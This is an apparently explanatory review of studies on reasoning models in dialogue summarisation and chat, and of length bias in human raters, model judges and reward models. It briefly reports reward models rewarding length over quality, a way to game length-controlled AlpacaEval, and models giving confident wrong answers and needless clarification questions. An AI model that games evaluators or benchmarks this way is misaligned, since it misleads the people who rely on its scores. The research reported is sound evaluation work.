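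Jin and colleagues paired OpenAI's o1 with GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, and Alibaba's QwQ-32B with Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. R1 and V3 share a base model. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that this is only a guess for o1 and GPT-4o, so the difference between those two models may have causes besides reasoning training.

The models summarised 819 messenger chats from SAMSum, 1,500 everyday spoken dialogues from DialogSum, 800 Chinese customer service conversations from CSDS, and long meeting transcripts from QMSum. The prompts included 10 example summaries for SAMSum, 20 for DialogSum and 5 for CSDS. Jin and colleagues chose those numbers by testing GPT-4o, and this might have slightly favoured the ordinary models. The QMSum prompts had no examples because the meetings were too long to leave room for them. For most QMSum prompts, the models had to summarise one topic in a meeting, such as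 what the group decided about a product's design.

The table gives ROUGE-1 scores (0 to 100) and the average summary length in words. Each cell lists the ordinary model's figure first and the reasoning model's second.

| Dialogues, with average reference length | Pair | ROUGE-1 | Words |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAMSum, 20 words | GPT-4o → o1 | 47.0 → 45.1 | 28.0 → 28.8 |
| | V3 → R1 | 47.2 → 43.9 | 28.2 → 29.8 |
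| | Qwen2.5 → QwQ | 44.9 → 43.6 | 30.5 → 27.4 |
| DialogSum, 19 words | GPT-4o → o1 | 40.8 → 38.0 | 31.2 → 33.9 |
| | V3 → R1 | 41.5 → 37.6 | 30.0 → 30.4 |
| | Qwen2.5 → QwQ | 39.2 → 36.1 | 31.1 → 29.8 |
| CSDS, 47 words | GPT-4o → o1 | 53.1 → 51.0 | 36.1 → 39.1 |
| | V3 → R1 | 54.4 → 51.5 | 34.5 → 38.0 |
| | Qwen2.5 → QwQ | 52.4 → 49.9 | 37.9 → 42.1 |
| QMSum product meetings, 65 words | GPT-4o → o1 | 30.8 → 29.5 | 162 → 195 |
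| | V3 → R1 | 28.8 → 25.6 | 225 → 207 |
| | Qwen2.5 → QwQ | 30.3 → 22.0 | 176 → 312 |

The QMSum word counts cover all the meetings because the paper doesn't break them down by type. It reports separate scores for academic and committee meetings, and every reasoning model also scores lower than its partner on both. The paper's combined scores for all QMSum meetings are unusable because those rows repeat the committee figures.

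The reasoning model scored lower in all twelve comparisons and also took longer. R1 needed 22 seconds to summarize an average SAMSum chat in about 30 words, while V3 needed 3 seconds.

### How much of the gap length can explain

The reasoning model wrote more in nine of the twelve comparisons, so the wordiness explanation has some support, but the differences are mostly tiny. On SAMSum, o1 and R1 wrote only one or two more words than their counterparts, while QwQ wrote three fewer than Qwen2.5 and still scored lower. QwQ also wrote less on DialogSum, and R1 wrote less than V3 on the meetings. Length can't explain the lower ROUGE scores in these three cases, because all the summaries were well over the reference length and writing less should have helped.

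The F1 formula gives a rough upper limit on the effect of length in the other cases. Padding V3's SAMSum summaries to R1's average length with words that match nothing would lower V3's ROUGE-1 from 47.2 to about 45.7. R1 scored 43.9, so its extra length accounts for at most 1.5 points of the 3.3-point gap. On DialogSum, extra length accounts for at most 0.3 of the 3.9 points between V3 and R1, but up to 2.1 of the 2.8 points between GPT-4o and o1. These estimates are approximate because they treat every dialogue as average.

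The meeting summaries fit the wordiness explanation better. Padding Qwen2.5's summaries from 176 words to 312 would lower its score from 30.3 to about 19, below QwQ's 22.0. Length could therefore explain the whole gap between the two models, and the same calculation gives the same result for o1. The excess here is also large enough for a reader to notice, since QwQ's summaries are nearly five times as long as the human-written references. Even GPT-4o, the briefest of the six models, wrote two and a half times as much as the references.

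In CSDS, by contrast, the references are longer than any of the models' summaries, and padding summaries this short raises BLEU. Adding useless words to V3's summaries until they matched R1's length would raise V3's BLEU from 21.4 to about 22, but R1 scored 17.9. The other two reasoning models also wrote more than their partners and scored lower, so something other than length must be responsible for the lower scores.

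The study's BERTScore results support the same conclusion. BERTScore uses a language model's numerical representations of words to match them by similarity of meaning in context, and it reports precision and recall separately. Extra words alone should lower precision but leave recall about the same or slightly higher. On SAMSum, DialogSum and the overall CSDS summaries, precision and recall were both lower for the reasoning model in all nine comparisons. The reasoning models' summaries therefore contained less of the references' content as well as more extra material.

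#### Different words for the same events

Jin and colleagues also measured novelty, the share of a summary's words that don't occur in the dialogue. On SAMSum it was between 0.68 and 0.70 for the reasoning models, between 0.65 and 0.67 for the ordinary ones and 0.60 for the reference summaries. The reasoning models had higher novelty on the other datasets too, apart from a near tie between o1 and GPT-4o on DialogSum. They seem to paraphrase more, and paraphrasing lowers word-overlap scores whatever the summary's length.

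Jin and colleagues take this as a sign of lower fidelity to the dialogue. New words can make a summary less faithful if they add new claims, but replacing "deaths" with "fatalities" leaves it just as faithful. Novelty counts both invented details and synonyms as new words, so it shows how the reasoning models' summaries differ without showing that they are worse.

### Rankings by other models

Jin and colleagues also looked beyond word overlap by asking three language models to rank the six summaries of each of 100 SAMSum dialogues for relevance, consistency, fluency, coherence and overall quality. The judges ranked V3 above R1 and Qwen2.5 above QwQ, with little difference between GPT-4o and o1.

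The three judges, V3, GPT-4o and Qwen2.5, were also the three ordinary models in the comparison. Each ranked its own summaries along with the others, and no reasoning model was a judge. The instructions told the judges to assess how well a summary agreed with the human reference, so they may have rewarded imitation of the reference, as ROUGE does. Their agreement with one another was moderate (Krippendorff's alpha between 0.55 and 0.58, where 1 is perfect), and their rankings correlated only weakly with the overlap metrics. Model judges can also be biased by length, but the summaries were so close in length that this probably mattered little. No people rated the summaries in this version of the study.

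Three model judges also graded R1's reasoning traces on the same dialogues. The traces scored well on relevance and logical validity, and less well on whether each step was useful and whether the reasoning went beyond paraphrase. However, the grades were almost unrelated to the quality of the resulting summaries. This suggests that bad reasoning didn't spoil the summaries, since better traces should then have led to better summaries.

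The revised version of *Reasoning or not?* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), published in *Expert Systems with Applications* in March 2026, adds an error analysis with human annotators. In that analysis, one group of models reasons verbosely and redundantly, while another is more concise but makes more logical and factual errors. The human annotations are better evidence about these faults than model judges alone could give, and they suggest that cutting the wordiness would not be enough to fix the summaries. The new abstract also makes a stronger claim than the old one, that reasoning models "systematically produce longer, less faithful summaries". The earlier lengths don't support "systematically", because the reasoning model wrote less in three of the twelve comparisons.

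### Clinical notes with reasoning on and off

In *When Reasoning Hurts*, Faisal (2026) avoids the problem of mismatched pairs by switching reasoning on and off in the same model. The task was to turn a doctor-patient conversation into a clinical note with four fixed sections. The test set had 326 conversations from three collections, and the prompt called for a concise note containing only information stated in the dialogue.

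| Model | ROUGE-1, off → on | First judge, 1–5 | Second judge, 1–5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.523 → 0.422 | 4.10 → 3.28 | 4.70 → 3.62 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.511 → 0.506 | 3.99 → 3.97 | 4.50 → 4.56 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 0.500 → 0.498 | 3.95 → 3.93 | 4.38 → 4.50 |

GPT-5.4's ROUGE scores were much lower with reasoning on, while the other two models' scores barely changed. The two judge models, GPT-5.4 mini and Gemma-4-E4B, also rated GPT-5.4 lower with reasoning on, so the loss is unlikely to come from the metric alone. Both judges were given the dialogue as well as the reference note, and no clinicians took part.

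The lower scores look more like a result of missing content than of wordiness. METEOR and chrF++, a metric that counts shared characters and words, both give extra weight to recall, so a long note shouldn't lower them much. Yet they fell by 21% and 23%, slightly more than ROUGE-1 did. The uncertainty around GPT-5.4's average also became several times wider with reasoning on, which suggests that some notes failed badly while others were fine. A long reasoning trace that left too little room for the note would produce this pattern. OpenAI warns developers about that risk, but Faisal doesn't report whether it happened.

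The size of the drop is also uncertain, because the figures weight the three collections equally even though one has 250 conversations and another only 10. GPT-5.4's scores fell most on the collection of 10, where the first judge's average went from 4.1 to 2.5. On the collection of 250, the same judge's average fell from 4.08 to 3.77.

### Counting facts instead of words

A much larger study by Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), *A Large-Scale Multi-Dimensional Empirical Study of LLMs for Conversation Summarization*, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about summaries. They scored 28 models on 1,800 conversations, some from SAMSum, DialogSum and QMSum. They mention Jin and colleagues' work among studies that rely too heavily on coarse similarity metrics, and they check facts instead.

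A model lists the key facts in each conversation, and people review the doubtful ones. Another model then checks each summary against the list and the dialogue. Completeness is the share of key facts that the summary includes. Conciseness is the share of the summary's sentences that contain at least one key fact, and faithfulness is the share of its claims that the dialogue supports. A summary can score well without matching the wording of a reference summary.

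Across all conversations, R1 scored higher than V3 on completeness (71.7% to 60.1%) and conciseness (83.4% to 75.8%), but slightly lower on faithfulness (95.7% to 96.2%). The table shows the five closest pairs on everyday chats (all from SAMSum and DialogSum) and on meetings, with the ordinary version first in each cell.

| Pair | Chats, completeness | Chats, conciseness | Chats, faithfulness | Meetings, completeness | Meetings, conciseness |
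|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 → R1 | 82.1 → 86.4 | 85.7 → 87.0 | 93.5 → 93.8 | 34.2 → 53.9 | 58.7 → 74.4 |
| Qwen3-235B | 74.1 → 79.0 | 85.0 → 93.7 | 91.7 → 90.2 | 41.9 → 55.0 | 62.3 → 71.5 |
| GLM-4.6 | 72.6 → 67.9 | 87.6 → 91.0 | 92.8 → 92.0 | 38.3 → 51.0 | 67.2 → 74.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 73.1 → 76.4 | 85.1 → 89.2 | 90.7 → 90.6 | 35.2 → 43.5 | 62.3 → 69.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 66.6 → 70.6 | 87.8 → 90.0 | 90.2 → 89.9 | 34.7 → 42.3 | 59.7 → 69.9 |

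Reasoning helped most on the meetings, where a model has to find a few decisions in thousands of words of talk. R1 beat V3 on all three measures for the everyday chats, although it had lost by three or four ROUGE points on the same kind of dialogue. In most other pairs, reasoning slightly reduced faithfulness, which gives some support to Jin and colleagues' concern about factual errors.

More thinking didn't reliably help, and some models with long traces did worse than others with shorter ones. R1 and GLM-4.6 both over-reasoned in their traces, whether or not this affected their summaries. R1 used nearly as much thinking on a brief customer service chat as on a long meeting, and GLM-4.6 used more on the simpler conversations.

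The name "conciseness" can mislead, because this measure counts sentences and ignores their length. Both summaries of the car accident would probably score 100%, since each of R1's two sentences contains an important fact and so does V3's only sentence. R1's summary would score higher on completeness because it mentions the mall. The conciseness measure lowers the score for a sentence that is all filler, but not for filler inside a useful sentence, such as R1's extra words about who told whom.

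Completeness is a form of recall, so writing more can raise it. The prompt in this study only asked for a summary of the conversation, with no examples or length limit, so reasoning models could have gained completeness by writing longer summaries. But longer summaries would be unlikely to score higher on conciseness as well unless the added sentences carried key facts, so at least some of the reasoning models' advantage probably comes from choosing better material.

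Zhou and colleagues collected 2,572 key facts for 300 everyday chats, an average of between eight and nine per chat. SAMSum's reference summaries average 20 words, which is too short to hold nearly that many. The reference writers evidently wanted much shorter summaries than the fact list would require, so part of the disagreement over reasoning models is about how much a summary should contain. That depends on the reader, since someone who missed the whole conversation might want all eight facts while someone with a specific question needs only one.

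## How length sways human and model judges

Word-overlap scores such as ROUGE and BLEU work poorly when a message has many good replies, so developers often show two replies to a person or a language model and ask which is better. These comparisons produce the best-known rankings of chat models and the training signal in RLHF. If judges favour long replies merely for being long, wordy models rank too high and training makes them wordier.

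People and model judges have both tended to prefer the longer reply, and in early tests model judges had the stronger preference. Statistical corrections can remove the advantage of length from a ranking, but they don't show whether voters had a good reason to prefer the longer replies. A reasoning model's reply might be longer because the model found something worth adding, or because it tends to add things.

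### From votes to rankings

The Bradley-Terry model turns pairwise votes into one score per model. It gives each model a strength β and assumes that

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(β_A − β_B)))

Software then finds the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable. Equal strengths mean an even chance, and a lead of 1 means a 73% chance of winning.

The model can also predict results for pairs that were never compared. If A beats B in three votes out of four, the odds are 3 to 1, and if B beats C in two out of three, they are 2 to 1. The predicted odds of A beating C are then 6 to 1, or about 86%. Real preferences may not fit this pattern, because A might be better at mathematics and C at small talk, and a single number per language model can't represent that. Leaderboards usually convert the strengths to a scale like the Elo ratings in chess, where a 100-point lead means winning about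 64% of the time.

Developers usually train reward models with the same formula. They replace β with the score the model gives each response, then adjust the model until the formula gives a high probability to the choices people made. Anything that predicts those choices, including length, can raise the score.

### Model judges and reward models in 2023

In *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models* (Saito, Wataoka and colleagues, 2023), a small model wrote 100 answers to each of three creative prompts, such as a request for a blog post about a trip to Hawaii. GPT-4 then compared pairs of answers in both orders, and a verdict that changed with the order counted as a draw. GPT-4 tended to choose the longer answer, and almost always did when the difference in length was large.

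The longer blog posts may have been better, so Saito and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on HH-RLHF, a collection of conversations in which people had already chosen between two versions. GPT-4 usually agreed with people who had chosen the longer version, but it often picked the longer version even when people had chosen the shorter one. The paper's measure of this bias is zero if a judge agrees with people equally often in both cases. GPT-4 scored 0.328 and GPT-3.5 scored 0.428.

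Human error may account for part of that gap. HH-RLHF has only one human choice per pair, and people also tended to choose the longer answer. If the longer answer is better most of the time, mistakes make up a larger share of the choices for shorter answers, so even a perfect judge would disagree with those choices more often.

Borisov and colleagues report that in Chiang and Lee's work on needless calculation, GPT-4, standing in for a reward model, systematically preferred long answers, even when the long answer was wrong and the short one was right.

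Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, studied how such preferences affect training. They started with small chat models trained by supervised fine-tuning (SFT), then applied RLHF on three kinds of data: long answers to general questions (WebGPT), technical questions from Stack Exchange, and multi-turn chats (RLCD). They compared responses of similar length from before and after RLHF to see how much of the gain in reward remained after controlling for length. In a separate run, they replaced the reward model with a reward based only on how close a response came to a target length. A panel of simulated raters, all built on OpenAI models, compared both the standard RLHF model and the length-only version with the SFT model.

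| Data | Tokens per response, SFT → RLHF | Share of reward gain not due to length | Win rate of ordinary RLHF | Win rate of length-only reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 → 230 | 2% | 58% | 56% |
| Stack Exchange | 203 → 257 | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| RLCD | 59 → 94 | 27% | 63% | 64% |

The length-only reward did about as well as reward models trained on preferences. This reflects badly on those reward models, but it doesn't mean that the raters cared only about length. On WebGPT, the length-only model's answers averaged just 118 tokens. When Singhal and colleagues sampled eight SFT answers and kept the longest, those answers averaged 141 tokens but had a win rate of only 48%. They suspect that a penalty for straying far from the original model kept the length-only model from padding its answers with repetition, so it learned to be more descriptive instead.

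Singhal and colleagues traced most of the problem to the reward models. When they balanced the WebGPT data so that longer answers won no more often than shorter ones, the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.72 to −0.13. But the reward model's accuracy at predicting preferences also fell, from 61.5% to 52.6%, which is barely better than guessing, so it had apparently learned little from that data besides length.

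Newer judges vary more in how length sways them. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found length biases in every reward model it tested, though the direction varied. An older model preferred wordy correct answers. Newer ones, trained on data chosen to remove that preference, could overcorrect and prefer a concise wrong answer to a correct one. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that length was still strongly associated with rank when models judged medical answers. Answers twice as long ranked 1.31 places higher, after accounting for which model wrote the answer and where it appeared. In medical conversations of two to eight turns, the difference was 1.66 to 3 places.

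### What people prefer

Human preferences for length vary widely between datasets. In the data behind *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026), the responses people chose averaged 956 characters and the ones they rejected 940, a difference of less than 2%. Averages this close can occur even when people strongly prefer longer responses to some requests and shorter responses to others.

Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) found a much stronger effect on its chat platform, where users occasionally compare two replies in the middle of a conversation. A reply 2,000 tokens shorter than its rival won 20% of the time, while one 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. But 2,000 tokens is more than a thousand words, so in many of these pairs one model may have done the whole task and the other only part of it.

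Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, compared what people say they want with what they reward. In their data, 1,396 people first rated the importance of qualities such as factuality and helpfulness, then scored 29,347 responses from 21 models. Length, formatting and refusals were at least as strongly linked to the scores as text-based measures of the surveyed qualities were. The median response had only 57 words, so even one twice as long would be quick to read.

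People also differed in how much they valued length. Those who asked for shorter answers in their written comments gave length less weight in their scores, even if they had asked in an earlier conversation, while those who asked for longer answers gave it more. Chen and colleagues could not estimate individual tastes well, because most people had only about six conversations, but assuming that length affects everyone's scores equally is clearly a simplification.

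The length people prefer also depends on the task. Borisov and colleagues cite research in which users often preferred short answers to simple tasks and wanted complex explanations only for complex subjects. Someone asking when to leave for a train might sensibly vote for the shorter reply, and someone asking for help with a business plan for the longer one.

### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

AlpacaEval, the set of 805 everyday instructions that Yin and colleagues also used, compares each model's replies with those of a fixed baseline, GPT-4 Turbo. GPT-4 Turbo also acts as the judge, giving a probability that the tested model's reply is better, and the win rate is the average of these probabilities. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) tried to estimate what the win rate would be if both models' replies were equally long.

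They first fit a regression to the judge's verdicts. For a tested model *m*, a baseline *b* and an instruction *x*,

P(*m* preferred) = logistic[ (θ_m − θ_b) + φ · tanh(Δ / *s*) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) γ_x ]

The logistic function is the one in the Bradley-Terry formula, which turns any number into a probability. The three terms inside the brackets are:

- Model: θ_m − θ_b is the tested model's general advantage over the baseline.
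- Length: Δ is the length of the tested model's reply minus that of the baseline's, and *s* is the standard deviation of those differences. The coefficient φ measures how strongly the verdicts follow length. The function tanh levels off at 1 and −1, so once a reply is much longer than its rival, further words hardly matter.
- Instruction: γ_x describes how hard the instruction is for the baseline, and ψ_m − ψ_b how differently the two models respond to that difficulty.

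Dubois and colleagues estimate the difficulties γ_x once, from all the models together. They then fit the other coefficients separately for each model, so adding a model to the leaderboard doesn't change the other models' scores.

The second step is to set Δ to zero, which removes the length term. The length-controlled win rate is the average of the resulting predictions over all 805 instructions. Suppose φ is 1 and the model and instruction terms are both zero. A reply one standard deviation longer than the baseline's has a length term of tanh(1), or 0.76, and a 68% chance of winning. With Δ at zero, the chance is 50%.

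A developer could exploit this correction by cutting a model's bad replies to a few characters. The regression would then attribute their losses to length and predict a high win rate at equal length. When Dubois and colleagues tried this with GPT-4's replies, the controlled win rate rose to 25.9%, while the raw win rate was 3.7%. They therefore added a mild penalty on large values of φ, which lowered the controlled win rate to 12.2% and hardly affected models whose replies had not been cut to exploit the correction.

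#### Asking for concise or detailed answers

Dubois and colleagues tested the correction by asking models either to be as concise as possible while keeping all necessary information or to answer in as much detail as possible. The baseline always used its standard prompt.

Each cell of the table gives the raw win rate and then the length-controlled one, in percent.

| Model | Concise prompt | Standard prompt | Detailed prompt |
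|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9 → 41.9 | 50.0 → 50.0 | 64.3 → 51.6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7 → 23.0 | 18.3 → 23.7 | 24.6 → 23.2 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4 → 21.6 | 15.8 → 30.2 | 23.2 → 33.8 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 → 18.2 | 15.7 → 25.3 | 24.4 → 30.3 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.4 → 15.8 | 9.2 → 19.3 | 12.8 → 22.0 |

Changing the prompt by one sentence moved GPT-4 Turbo's raw win rate by 41 points, but its length-controlled win rate by only 10. The correction also worked well for Mixtral. For Claude 2.1, the spread shrank only from 15 points to 12, and for GPT-3.5 Turbo it grew slightly. Relative to the size of the scores, the variation still fell, from 25% to 10% on average. Controlled scores still drop under the concise prompt, which could mean that the correction is too weak or that the concise answers left out something useful.

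Correcting for length raised the win rates of models with short replies. The June 2023 version of GPT-4, which averaged 1,140 characters per reply against the baseline's 2,049, rose from 15.8% to 30.2%. The win rates of several open models with long replies fell, perhaps because their developers had tuned them to do well on AlpacaEval.

Correcting for length also brought the ranking closer to that of Chatbot Arena, where people vote. The rank correlation rose from 0.94 to 0.98, although with 38 models the improvement falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (*p* = 0.07). This suggests that length affected the raw scores more than it affects people's votes. The corrected scores may still have a length bias, because Arena voters may have one too.

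### Style control in Chatbot Arena

On Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, visitors type any prompt, see replies from two unnamed models and vote for one. *Does style matter?* (2024), by LMSYS, the research group then running the site, applied a similar correction to these votes. LMSYS added four variables to the Bradley-Terry model that the site had always fitted. They measure how the two replies differ in length and in the number of headers, lists and bold passages.

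The length variable is the difference between the two replies' lengths divided by their sum. A difference of 20 tokens gives 0.02 for replies of 520 and 500 tokens, but 0.33 for replies of 40 and 20 tokens. The fit estimates a coefficient for each style variable along with each model's strength. A model's controlled score is this strength, which excludes the part of its record that the style variables explain.

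Length had the largest coefficient, 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. If the coefficients are per standard deviation, as is usual, a reply one standard deviation longer than the other would win about 56% of the votes between otherwise equal models.

| Model | Original rank | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
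| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

When LMSYS controlled for length and formatting, two small models lost much of their surprisingly high standing, while Anthropic's models rose. Formatting accounts for more of these changes than its small coefficients suggest. Claude 3 Opus gained eight places when LMSYS controlled only for formatting and two when it controlled only for length. Long replies usually have more headers and lists, so the effects of length and formatting can't be cleanly separated using the votes.

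According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, style also affected votes on search answers differently from votes in ordinary chat, so the site went back to the ordinary Bradley-Terry model for its search rankings in August 2025. In May 2026, it added terms for two other biases it had found in a new set of votes, one toward the reply on the left and one toward models from the same company as the earlier turns of the conversation.

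### When the correction removes real quality

Suppose models A and B answer 200 requests. On 100 of them, their replies are equally long and each model wins 50 votes. On the other 100, A's replies are twice as long as B's and A wins 70 votes. A's raw win rate is 120 out of 200, or 60%. Correcting for length removes the 20 extra wins attributed to A's longer replies, so its length-controlled win rate is 50%.

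A's extra sentences might tell people things they need, such as that the station's main entrance is closed this week. Or they might only restate the question, while voters in a hurry take the longer reply as a sign of effort. The votes are the same in both cases, so no analysis of the win rate can distinguish them. An experiment could, for instance by padding B's replies to the length of A's without adding any information.

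| | Extra words are useful | Extra words only look thorough |
|---|---|---|
| A's raw win rate | 60% | 60% |
| A's length-controlled win rate | 50% | 50% |
| A's win rate on the 100 longer replies, after padding B's | 70% | 50% |

The correction is right if A's extra words only look thorough, but it takes away a deserved advantage if they are useful. Dubois and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes one wants to compare models at equal length. LMSYS warns that length may go along with real quality, and gives the example of a worked explanation for a reasoning question, which is what one would expect from a reasoning model.

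#### Experiments that change the length

In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) came close to running such an experiment with practising lawyers. They had Claude Opus 4.6 produce legal work at three intended levels of quality, and the lawyers chose one document from each pair. The version meant to be better was also longer in 99.3% of comparisons. The team then roughly reversed the length gap by generating new, longer versions of the weaker documents. For example, if the excellent document had 2,000 words and the weaker one 1,200, the new target was 2,800. Twelve of the lawyers returned to judge 300 of these pairs.

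Before the change, they had preferred the excellent document in 70.3% of these pairs. Afterward, they preferred it in 43.7%. Yang and colleagues describe this with a simple model in which *Q* is the advantage of quality and *L* that of length, in percentage points:

50 + *Q* + *L* = 70.3

50 + *Q* − *L* = 43.7

This gives *L* = 13.3 and *Q* = 7.0, so about two-thirds of the excellent documents' original advantage was associated with length. Yang and colleagues do not call this bias. The longer rewrites may contain more useful analysis, and padding the documents with empty text would have been a cleaner test.

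In the original votes, the size of the length gap also made little difference to how often lawyers chose the better document when it was longer. They chose it 64% of the time when the gap was smallest and 66% when it was largest. They may have responded to which document was longer rather than to the number of extra words. The AlpacaEval and Arena corrections both assume that a bigger gap has a bigger effect, at least up to a point, so neither would fit these votes well.

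For model judges, *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested filler and content separately. Five judges compared pairs of responses. In some pairs the longer response had added filler, and in others the shorter response was missing part of its content. All five preferred the complete response to the truncated one, with accuracies between 88% and 100%. On the padded pairs, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o marked down the filler, while the other three tended to prefer the longer response regardless of what it added. A judge's preference for complete answers therefore doesn't show that it can recognise padding.

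Borisov and colleagues also cite the work behind AdapAlpaca, a version of AlpacaEval that compares replies of similar length. That work attributes the success of longer replies mainly to the amount of information in them. This is a reason not to treat every vote for a longer reply as a mistake, though a longer reply can still contain more information than the person wanted.

### Reasoning models in preference tests

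*Learning to Reason with LLMs* (OpenAI, 2024) includes a human comparison of o1-preview and GPT-4o. People saw unlabelled replies from both models to difficult open-ended prompts. They strongly preferred o1-preview for data analysis, programming and mathematics, but not for some language tasks, such as personal writing. OpenAI didn't publish the lengths of the replies, so o1-preview's weaker results in writing could come from wordiness, tone or something else. The two models also differed in more than reasoning.

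DeepSeek-R1's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval was 87.6%, compared with 70.0% for its ordinary counterpart, DeepSeek-V3. The judge was given the final replies without the thinking traces. DeepSeek reported that R1's replies averaged 2,218 characters. That is about 8% longer than the GPT-4 Turbo baseline's average, so R1 didn't win by writing far more than its opponent. But GPT-4 Turbo did all the judging, with no human votes.

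#### Claude with and without thinking

Comparing the same model with thinking on and off is more informative. Scale AI's Showdown included three such pairs from the Claude family in September 2025. In each cell of the table, the non-thinking model comes first.

| Model | Rank, no controls | Rank, length controlled | Score, all controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 2, 2 | 1, 3 | 1094, 1067 |
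| Claude Opus 4 | 6, 6 | 3, 8 | 1066, 1039 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 5, 7 | 3, 9 | 1075, 1033 |

Without controls, thinking made no difference to two of the ranks and lowered the third by two places. Controlling for length raised the versions without thinking and lowered those with it. This would happen if thinking had made the replies longer and voters had rewarded the length. It would also happen if the token counts included the thinking traces, which the published description doesn't rule out.

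Voters also preferred replies that took longer to load, even though delays make a chatbot worse to use. Scale AI suspects that voters took the wait as a sign of careful work, but other differences between the models could explain the preference. The full set of controls includes loading time, and this is part of why the thinking versions score lower. In direct comparisons between the thinking and non-thinking versions, thinking helped on difficult prompts and had little effect on easier ones, which made up most of the traffic.

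A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored almost the same on Arena with and without thinking in spring 2026. CodeSOTA's *AI Text Arena*, a copy of the site's ranking, lists it at 1502 points with thinking and 1501 without, each with a margin of 6 points. MUFG's *ArenaAI global ranking of top 40 AI language models* (2026) shows the two versions in first and second place on April 8, while Opus 4.5 was 11th with thinking and 13th without. On the same list, GPT-5.4 ranked 6th at high effort and 16th at its standard setting, but a reasoning version of Grok 4.20 ranked three places below another version of the model.

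Harder prompts don't always favour thinking either. LMArena's *Studying the Frontier* compares each model's score on expert-level prompts with its score on prompts in general, using votes from December 2025 with style control. The median difference was +15 points for thinking models and −9 for non-thinking models. But Claude Opus 4.5 gained 85 points without thinking and 52 with it.

Style control complicates all of these results. If thinking made Opus 4.6 write longer replies, a length-controlled score would leave out the effect of that extra length on votes, whether voters liked it or were put off by it. A tie in controlled scores means the two versions are about equally popular after an adjustment for style. To learn whether thinking changed the length of the replies, one would need to measure them.

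As of late October 2026, the last such pair to join Arena's main text ranking was Claude Opus 4.8's, in June. Most newer Claude models appear there under an effort level such as "high" or "max".

### Nine ratings instead of one vote

Some developers now ask people to rate directly the qualities that length can be mistaken for. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how the company did this for Beam, an open reasoning model. Five annotators compared each pair of replies and rated them from 1 to 5 on nine attributes: safety, correctness, constraint following, intent understanding, coverage, proactivity, focus, clarity and tone. Coverage means addressing all relevant parts of the request in enough depth, and focus means avoiding tangents, filler and repetition. A longer reply should therefore score higher on coverage if it adds something needed and lower on focus if it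 rambles.

Every two weeks, the company collected ratings of the latest model versions' replies to 200 to 300 prompts. Coverage had the most influence on annotators' overall preferences when the model was weak. As the model improved, coverage mattered less and focus mattered more. Perhaps once replies reliably contain what people need, extra text is more likely to annoy them. If so, a length bonus learned from votes on an early model would be wrong for a later one.

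One general factor accounted for most of the variation in the nine ratings and had a correlation of 0.95 with overall preference. This suits the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes a single scale of quality. It may also mean that annotators formed an overall impression and then adjusted their ratings for focus and clarity to match.

Reflection AI used the human labels to calibrate a model judge. It tried many wordings of the judge's instructions and kept the one that produced the best agreement with people. With that wording, the judge agreed with people more than they agreed with one another. The judge then compared Beam's replies with those of six other models on 455 open-ended prompts. It predicted that Beam would win 56.5% of comparisons with GLM-5.2, another open model, and Beam won 56.3% when human raters chose. One accurate prediction of an overall win rate is encouraging, but that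 rate could hide errors that go in opposite directions on different kinds of request.

Even with all nine attributes in its instructions, the reward model that Reflection AI used in training still gave longer responses higher scores. The company therefore subtracted a penalty that grew steadily with the length of the final answer, and penalized reasoning effort separately. This at least treats the reply and the thinking trace as different problems. But like the corrections in AlpacaEval and Arena, the length penalty doesn't depend on content, so only the reward for quality can offset the penalty on a useful sentence.

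After training on tasks where it sometimes had to ask the user for missing information, Beam also began adding needless follow-up questions in ordinary chats. Reflection AI added one automatic check for unnecessary content and another for replies that withheld content, such as by asking for clarification when an answer would do. It weighted each check by how well the check matched human labels, and the needless questions became less common.

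The report also states that at higher reasoning effort, Beam was more likely to commit to a wrong answer to a factual question. Before the company trained it to admit ignorance, Beam gave wrong answers at high effort to 41% of the test questions it declined to answer at low effort. Training reduced this to 12%. A preference vote could easily miss this fault, because a voter who doesn't know the answer might well prefer the confident reply, whatever its length.

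## Training models to think before they chat

Most reasoning models learn to think by working on math and code problems, where a program can check the answer. Developers can also train a model to think before ordinary chat replies by rewarding replies that a reward model rates highly. Experiments with this method give the best evidence that reasoning improves conversation. In the most thorough one, thinking raised every starting model's scores on everyday requests. The researchers measured reply length for one pair of models, and replies lengthened by about the same amount with and without thinking.

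### Rewarding the reply and ignoring the thoughts

In *Thinking LLMs*, Wu, Lan and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt to train a model to think before it chats, using a method called Thought Preference Optimization (TPO). They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chat model from Meta, and prompted it to write down its thoughts before responding. For each training instruction, they sampled eight outputs and had a judge model score the replies without seeing the thoughts, so thoughts were rewarded only when they led to better replies. They then paired the highest-scoring output with the lowest-scoring one, thoughts included, and trained the model to favour the better one using DPO, a method that learns directly from such pairs. They repeated this cycle up to four times, with 5,000 new instructions each time.

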